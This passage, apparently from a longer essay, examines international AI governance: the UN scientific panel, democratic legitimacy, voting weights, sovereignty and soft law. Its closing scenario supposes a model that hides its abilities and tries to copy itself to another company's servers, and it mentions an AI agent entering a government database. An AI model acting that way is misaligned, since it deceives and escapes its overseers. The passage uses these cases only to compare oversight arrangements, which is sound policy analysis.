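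Governments disagreed about the Panel's independence while designing it. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding its work, while rich countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence, according to a Council on Foreign Relations account by someone who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would approve reports by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, so that no single member could delete a finding. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) preferred several parallel assessments, including a UN process with deep government involvement, because no one body can be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once.

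At the July press conference, an AFP reporter said that describing climate science had not worked, and asked whether the AI panel would be similarly limited if it could not make recommendations. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the political wrangling over the climate panel's summary. Besides, governments mostly ignored the climate warnings because cutting emissions was expensive, and recommendations from the same scientists would not have made it cheaper. Separating scientific findings from recommendations seems sensible as long as someone else makes the decision about risk.

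### Can decisions above the state be democratic?

In "Can International Organizations Be Democratic?" (1999), Dahl doubted that they could, arguing that ordinary citizens have little control over foreign policy even in established democracies. They would have less control over an international body, which is further away and deals with matters that few of them follow. A world democracy would also be so large that it would have to delegate almost everything. If everyone alive spoke for one second at a meeting, it would last about 260 years.

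Dahl thought that international organisations were systems of bargaining among officials. He did not conclude that they were useless, but he thought that people should count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage when deciding whether to create one. By that reasoning, an AI authority might be worth having if it prevented a catastrophe that national democracies could not, but its creators should not pretend that an annual meeting of ministers gave citizens control over it.

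In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more achievable standard for legitimacy, meaning the right to rule. They thought that state consent was too weak a test, because many governments do not represent their people, and that full global democracy was too demanding. In their view, a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It should also respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives, and follow its own rules and purposes. Finally, it should give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these standards and to challenge its goals.

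The UN panel does fairly well by this standard, partly because it has little power. Most democracies that voted supported it, though the United States did not. At first it was less clear whether outsiders could check its work, because governments never agreed on detailed rules for the panel. Britain asked the members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. A body that could halt a training run would need to be far more open, but publishing all its evidence might show other developers how to build a dangerous model.

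Many democratic theorists start from the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For AI this seems to favour including the whole world, since an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would also harm countries without AI laboratories. But the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nearly any decision might affect nearly anyone, so the principle taken literally would give everyone a vote on everything. A rival principle gives a say only to people who have to obey the rule. Under that principle, the countries whose companies were stopped by a ban on large training runs would mainly decide on it, and a Kenyan protected by the ban would have no vote. The first principle seems more appropriate for a rule meant to prevent extinction.

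Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, applied such ideas to AI in "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022). They criticized the usual practice of judging AI governance by its outcomes while neglecting how it reaches decisions. They argued that legitimacy requires a minimum level of democracy, and that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks it. A defender of expert rule could answer that procedure matters little if everyone dies, but people disagree about which outcomes are good and how likely they are, so someone still has to choose the procedure for deciding.

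### Counting states, people or chips

A worldwide body that voted on AI rules would have to decide how much each country's vote counted. It could give each state one vote, as the General Assembly does, or weight votes by population or AI capability. The capability figures here are shares of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The UN panel reports these as 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. The last column gives shares of the panel's seats, although its members do not vote on behalf of their countries.

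| | One vote per state | By population | By computing power | Seats on the UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 75% | 5% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 15% | 5% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | Below 10% | 2.5% |
| The EU's 27 members | 14% | 5% | Below 10% | 25% |
| Africa's 54 states | 28% | 19% | Below 10% | 20% |

If each state had one vote, Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count as much as India, and a two-thirds majority of states could represent less than a tenth of the world's population. If votes were weighted by population, the seven largest countries could outvote the other 186, and an American would have no more influence than anyone else over an industry based largely in the United States.

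If countries had votes in proportion to their computing power, the United States could pass rules alone, even if they needed two-thirds of the votes. China could veto a rule only if the threshold were above 85%, because all other countries together would have exactly 85% of the votes. The International Monetary Fund has a somewhat similar system. Its biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States can block them because it has about 16%.

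Adopting a rule could require more than one kind of majority, such as most states and the states with most of the computing power. That would protect small countries from having rules forced on them and give the United States a veto. But none of these systems would make a major power obey a decision it had voted against, so they are better at showing how much support a rule has than at replacing great-power agreement.

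### Governments that do not represent their people

All three voting systems assume that a government speaks for its country. Ressa said in July that 74% of the world's people live under autocratic rule. The figure is close to recent estimates by V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, which classifies India as an autocracy. Counting India as a democracy would lower the figure to about 56%.

Weighting votes by population does not necessarily give power to people. China's 17% of the vote would go to the Communist Party, whose leaders Chinese voters cannot remove. Excluding autocracies would avoid this, but would also leave China out of decisions that cannot work without it.

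Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, only democracies' consent counts towards legitimacy, so a rule that China rejected could be legitimate and still fail to contain AI. A deal between the United States and China could contain it, but would have the consent of only one democracy. Such a deal might still be worth making, as the Cold War treaties with the Soviet Union were. Those treaties protected Soviet citizens from some dangers without giving them a vote. Other democracies could later make an AI deal more legitimate by endorsing it, but they would find it hard to refuse one already in force.

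Autocracy also affects the experts. A scientist who contradicts the government may lose their job in a democracy and face worse punishment in a dictatorship. Members of the UN panel have promised not to take instructions from any government, but that promise cannot protect them or their families from retaliation at home.

### Who takes part now

In 2024, the UN counted which countries had joined seven major AI initiatives and found that 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) repeats this figure. The 118 make up three-fifths of the UN's members, which is a better sign of exclusion than the fact that only the G7 states had joined all seven, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers that no other country could join.

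The UN has tried to include them through its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All member states could attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Governments, organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions over six months (UN, 2026). Participants discussed opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. Guterres said his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD).

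The number of submissions shows that many people wanted to be heard, but the respondents were self-selected and nobody had to act on what they wrote. The Dialogue cannot make rules. Chatham House had warned that meeting in Geneva and New York would create travel costs and visa problems for some participants. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

Citizens' assemblies are meant to reach people who would never write to the UN. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. The evidence on AI is limited, and the exercises have been small or dealt with narrow questions.

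In 2023 the British group Connected by Data recruited 11 people to reflect the population of England. They followed events around the Bletchley summit for several days and then wrote recommendations, including a global governing body for AI that included citizens. The group was too small to show what the country thinks, but its members were able to discuss the subject and agree on proposals.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, funded a much larger exercise the same year, run by researchers at Stanford University. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots in small online groups, and the researchers surveyed their opinions before and after. Most participants accepted that chatbots could behave like humans or remember past conversations as long as users knew about it. People in all four countries became more positive about AI. But Meta had chosen to ask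 how a company should design its product. Nobody asked the participants how fast companies should develop AI, or whether they should develop it at all.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes putting that question to a citizens' assembly that represents all humanity and is independent of both governments and AI laboratories. If the assembly had 1,000 members chosen purely by lottery, about 178 would come from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States. Nearly half of the world's countries would average less than one member each.

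Such an assembly would be well suited to judging how much risk is acceptable, since that is a question about values. It would still need experts to explain the facts and governments to enforce its decision. The Chinese government might also restrict how organisers recruit its citizens, or punish participants who criticised its policies. A more modest campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to connect local assemblies to the UN's Global Dialogue. This would give their conclusions an audience, but no more power than the Dialogue has.

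Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and about three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. Respondents did not have to choose between such laws and cheaper or better AI, and their support might shrink if they had to.

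Another 2025 survey, by the Pew Research Center, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Many people therefore seem to want international rules but distrust the two governments that would have to agree on them. A deal between those two might be more acceptable abroad if other countries helped write or check it.

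### Does including more countries slow agreement?

Negotiating a treaty among many states is usually slow. Over 150 states negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it did not take effect until 1994. An AI treaty that took 21 years would be useless. But the convention has lasted well, and even the United States, which never ratified it, follows most of its rules.

Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties from smaller forums tended to work better, but small groups also tend to choose easier problems and like-minded partners. A wide consensus may not last, as the United States showed when it changed its position on the UN panel. An agreement's success seems to depend more on whether it benefits the countries that could later wreck it.

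The ozone treaty began with 24 countries and the European Community in 1987. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch to safer chemicals. Restraining the leading powers first would suit AI too, because few other countries can currently train a frontier model. But if the 118 countries outside the main AI governance initiatives get neither a say nor a share of the benefits, some will have little reason to refuse a company that wants to build a data centre where the rules don't apply.

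## How much sovereignty would states have to give up?

A country may refuse to join an AI agreement if outsiders would decide what happens on its territory, even if it gets a say in the agreement and a share of the benefits. Governments usually base this objection on sovereignty.

But a state also exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a rule. In 1923 Germany argued before an international court that its neutrality in the war between Poland and Russia had entitled it to turn the ship *Wimbledon* away from the Kiel Canal. The judges held that Germany had opened the canal by signing the Treaty of Versailles, and that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by making a promise, because the power to make promises is part of sovereignty. Germany had signed that treaty under threat of invasion, so a state's consent can be legally valid even when it is given under heavy pressure.

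### Five degrees of control

| Limit | What a state loses | What it gains | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Some secrecy | Early warning of accidents elsewhere | After Chernobyl, states agreed in 1986 to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could spread across borders. |
| Common standards | Freedom to write its own rules on a subject | Protection from other countries' lax rules | After the *Titanic* sank, maritime states agreed on rules for lifeboats. |
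| Inspection | Control over what foreigners see | Evidence that others are complying | Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. |
| Outside approval | The last word on an activity at home | A say in whether others may do it | No bank can open in the euro area without the European Central Bank's approval. |
| Enforcement against its will | The ability to refuse | Confidence that others cannot refuse either | UN inspectors destroyed Iraq's chemical weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. |

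A government that sends reports, follows standards and admits inspectors still decides for itself what to do next. It loses that control once it needs outside approval, and there are few good precedents for this. The euro countries accepted such a requirement when they already shared a currency, a court and an elected parliament, and Iraq came under one just after losing a war. It is hard to find a case in which the United States or China let an outside body forbid a profitable activity at home, as an order to stop training a model would.

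How much a state gives up also depends on how much the rule covers. A duty to get approval for the largest training runs would affect a handful of companies, whereas a duty to report every use of AI would affect every hospital and bank. Whether the state can reverse its decision matters too. Britain took back its powers from the European Union by leaving in 2020, at some economic cost. A country that had dismantled its chip factories under an AI treaty would find it much harder to recover its old position.

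### The American objection

The Trump administration objects above all to control by international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and also rejected global governance of AI (Axios, 2025). The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports the American argument that overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that people will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The American speech also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that it said endanger progress.

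Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also compared people who fear AI to people who had warned about global warming (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026).

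The worry about tyranny deserves an answer, because people seeking power would have good reason to try to capture an agency that could stop any training run in the world. Americans can also vote out a president who regulates AI badly, but they could not vote out an international official. Still, a few actors already hold much of the power over AI. American chip controls apply to foreign factories and data centres, whose workers cannot vote in American elections.

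Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in 2025 that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. That is accurate for the UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue, neither of which can regulate, but would be less so for the licences and independent oversight that some people have since proposed.

Washington accepts some international commitments on AI. Two days after Kratsios warned the Council in September 2026 against a drift towards global governance, the United States agreed to set up an incident channel with China. The administration evidently objects much less to a direct agreement between two governments than to an independent body with its own powers.

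### China and equal sovereignty

China's deputy foreign minister put "sovereign equality" first among five principles for governing AI (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). On this view, every country, whatever its size or wealth, has a right to develop AI and to take part in decisions about it. Ma also asked states to resist "overstretching of the national security concept", which sounds like China's usual complaint about American chip controls.

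China's position has been fairly consistent. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on suppliers of AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposed using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said in 2024 that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). In September 2026 he told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua.

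China wants a global framework, but one with "broad consensus", and a state that can withhold its consent does not have to accept anything it dislikes. China supports a role for the UN and the United States rejects one, but their positions are therefore closer than they sound, since neither government has offered to let an outside body stop its laboratories.

The principle of non-interference also protects the Communist Party's control over what Chinese people can read. China might accept a limit on computing power but refuse any standard that affected its censorship. China has not always respected other countries' freedom to make their own rules. In October 2025 it claimed authority over foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, though it suspended that rule a month later.

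### AI on a country's own terms

Many developing countries want protection from foreign companies and powerful states more than from international bodies. At the Security Council in September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that it refused to become a "lab rat". Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled the technology that had helped enslave Africans and the gunpowder that had killed them. According to the United Nations account, he asked for a global framework to limit the harm from concentrating so much power in a few countries and companies.

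These governments want stricter rules for the leading developers and more freedom for themselves. According to Xinhua, participants at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 asked for human control of frontier models, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said there that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

The two aims could conflict. A treaty that froze training at today's level would formally apply equally to every country, but the United States would keep the best models and most of the chips, while Nigeria would have to promise not to catch up. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for much the same reason, and Jaswant Singh, who became its foreign minister in 1998, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In return, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did offer countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy and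 a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. An AI treaty could offer countries without frontier models cheap access to models and shared pools of chips, which would be more useful to most of them than the right to train a frontier model.

The US government thinks that countries can be too independent. Helberg, its under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that countries will fall behind if each tries to own its computers, data and models, as he believes the UN wants. He instead recommends "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

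Helberg is probably right that a small country's own frontier model would be expensive and soon out of date, but countries that rely on American AI also depend on American politics, in which they have no vote. Washington announced limits on chip sales to most of the world in January 2025 and dropped them in May. The Trump administration also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head* (Roytburg, 2026).

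### What a state loses by refusing

A state that accepts no limits on its sovereignty may still lack control of AI within its borders. Australia had not signed away any authority when a foreign company's software, an OpenAI agent, got into one of its government databases.

At the Council's 2025 debate, Yoshua Bengio warned states not to "cede our collective human and national sovereignty" to companies or their models (United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). A year later, Sam Altman, whose company would gain power if governments did nothing, told the Council that governments "accountable to the people that they serve" should help shape the biggest decisions (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

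A government should compare the control it would have under a rule with the control it would have without one, rather than with complete independence. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued more generally in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that for most states sovereignty had come to mean membership in good standing of the bodies that manage the world's affairs, because a state outside them could achieve little.

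The argument is strongest for small countries, which have no frontier laboratory to restrain. The United States would give up a freedom it is using now, and it could reduce some of the danger by regulating its own companies. The argument also gives no basis for choosing which rule to accept, so the leader of a single superintelligence project could use it to justify ruling everyone else.

### Why states choose soft law

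Even governments that want a rule often prefer a weak one. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain why in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000). They call a rule hard if it is legally binding, precise, and interpreted and applied by a body that states have authorized to do so. A rule becomes softer as any of these features weakens.

Hard law makes states' promises more believable because the consequences of breaking them are worse, and it gives states a way to settle questions that the drafters did not foresee. But it takes longer to negotiate and has higher "sovereignty costs", which are greatest when an outside body can make unexpected decisions, or when a rule affects national security or a government's relations with its own citizens. Soft law is easier to negotiate, limits sovereignty less, and lets states learn about a subject before they commit.

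AI affects national security, changes quickly, and is becoming part of how governments deal with citizens. Abbott and Snidal's theory therefore predicts mostly soft law on AI, even if every government wants to reduce the danger.

| Rule | Legally binding? | Precise? | Does another body have power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | No | In places | No |
| Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction | Yes | In places | A committee, without penalties |
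| Council of Europe's AI convention | Once in force, for states that ratify | In places | A conference of the parties, without penalties |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Inspectors, and a council led by the United States and China |

A rule can be softer in some respects than in others. The United States and China could leave their incident channel non-binding but specify exactly which events require a warning and within how many hours. Neither would lose much freedom, and each could tell when the other had failed to give a warning.

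States can also take back power they have given away. When the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, its members agreed that rulings in trade disputes would stand unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject them. The United States won many cases and complied with some that it lost, for example by dropping steel tariffs in 2003. But it came to think the appeal judges were inventing obligations, and it blocked new appointments. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. The United States could disable an AI agency in the same way if the agency ruled against an American company.

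### Is there a trilemma?

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that states cannot fully combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy. He set out this "trilemma" in 2000 and developed it in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011). Deep integration means that goods and money cross borders as easily as they move within a country, which requires much the same rules everywhere. If states remain sovereign under deep integration, each has to adopt the rules that traders and investors demand, whatever its voters want. If voters are to choose the common rules, they need a democratic government above states. If voters in each country choose their own rules, the rules will differ and integration will be incomplete, but Rodrik prefers this arrangement.

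In a July 2015 referendum, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms that the country's creditors had proposed. About a week later the government accepted similar or harsher terms, because the alternative was probably to leave the euro.

Worldwide protection from AI can conflict with sovereignty and democracy. Suppose voters in nine countries would accept a 1% chance of a worldwide catastrophe in return for the benefits of AI, and voters in a tenth would accept 5%. If the tenth country goes ahead, all ten face the 5% risk. The other nine can try to overrule its government, persuade its government to overrule its voters, or accept the higher risk. No voting system removes this conflict, because everyone shares one level of risk, but it shrinks as voters in different countries come to want similar limits.

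A country can have expertise, democratic say and sovereignty together if its voters decide how much risk to accept and its scientists measure whether a model exceeds the limit. The three therefore do not form a trilemma of this kind. They conflict when experts can overrule voters, which can happen within one country, or when everyone affected has a vote, since a Kenyan could then help decide what an American laboratory does. States can compromise on many of these conflicts, for instance by letting experts act for a month before elected politicians decide, but a particular training run must either continue or stop.

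### Stopping one training run

Suppose an American company is three weeks into a 60-day training run. Tests suggest the model is hiding some of its abilities and has tried to copy itself to another company's servers. The company thinks it can fix the problem after training, but several outside evaluators disagree. The table compares four ways of deciding whether to halt the run, assuming states have set up each body and given it the powers it needs.

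| Arrangement | Who decides? | How fast? | Who can refuse? | Who has no say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World agency | Its director, advised by experts | Hours or days | Nobody in law, but the United States in practice | Voters everywhere, including Americans |
| US-China commission | Officials from both governments | Days, if they already share the data | One or both governments, depending on the voting rule | The other 191 UN members |
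| Assembly of all states | Two-thirds of the governments voting | About a week at best | Nobody in law, but the United States in practice | People whose governments do not represent them |
| National regulators with a common panel | The American regulator | Days, or weeks if it waits for the panel | The regulator can ignore the panel | Everyone outside the United States |

A world agency could act quickly and would have the necessary experts on staff. But unless it had its own forces, it would depend on American police and courts to make an American company obey an order to stop. A president who called the order a globalist scheme could tell the company to continue, and the agency would then have to ask other states to punish the United States.

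The effect of a US-China commission depends heavily on what happens when the two sides disagree. Suppose each side's experts recognise a dangerous run 80% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If either side can halt a run, the commission stops 96% of dangerous runs and 19% of safe ones. If both must agree to halt it, those figures fall to 64% and 1%.

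Politics would make both rules work worse than that. China would be tempted to object to safe American runs in order to catch up, and the United States would be tempted to excuse its own dangerous ones. The rest of the world would prefer the rule that lets either side stop a run, because it would share the danger but get little of the profit.

An assembly of all states could act faster than its reputation suggests, because it can vote without consensus. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 2 March the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that it withdraw. Russia did not comply, and the vote was not binding. Even if a treaty made the Assembly's votes binding, the United States would probably resist an order from governments that mostly had no frontier AI companies of their own at stake.

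States would give up the least sovereignty by relying on national regulators, which can enforce their decisions because they have government backing. But an American regulator would give too little weight to deaths abroad and might worry about falling behind China. If the laboratory were in Shanghai, Americans would likewise have to rely on a Chinese regulator. Advice from a common panel would help only if it came in time. The UN's scientific panel took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, and this run has less than six weeks left.

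States could combine some of these arrangements. For example, national regulators could promise to pause a run for 14 days whenever a small emergency group from the common panel asked, and then decide for themselves. If the run used 100,000 H100 chips, which cost about $2 an hour each to rent in 2025, the pause would cost about $67 million in idle computing. That is about 2% of the price of the chips, and the company could use them for other work in the meantime. To stop rivals from using pauses to slow each other down, the rules could allow only one per run unless new evidence appeared.
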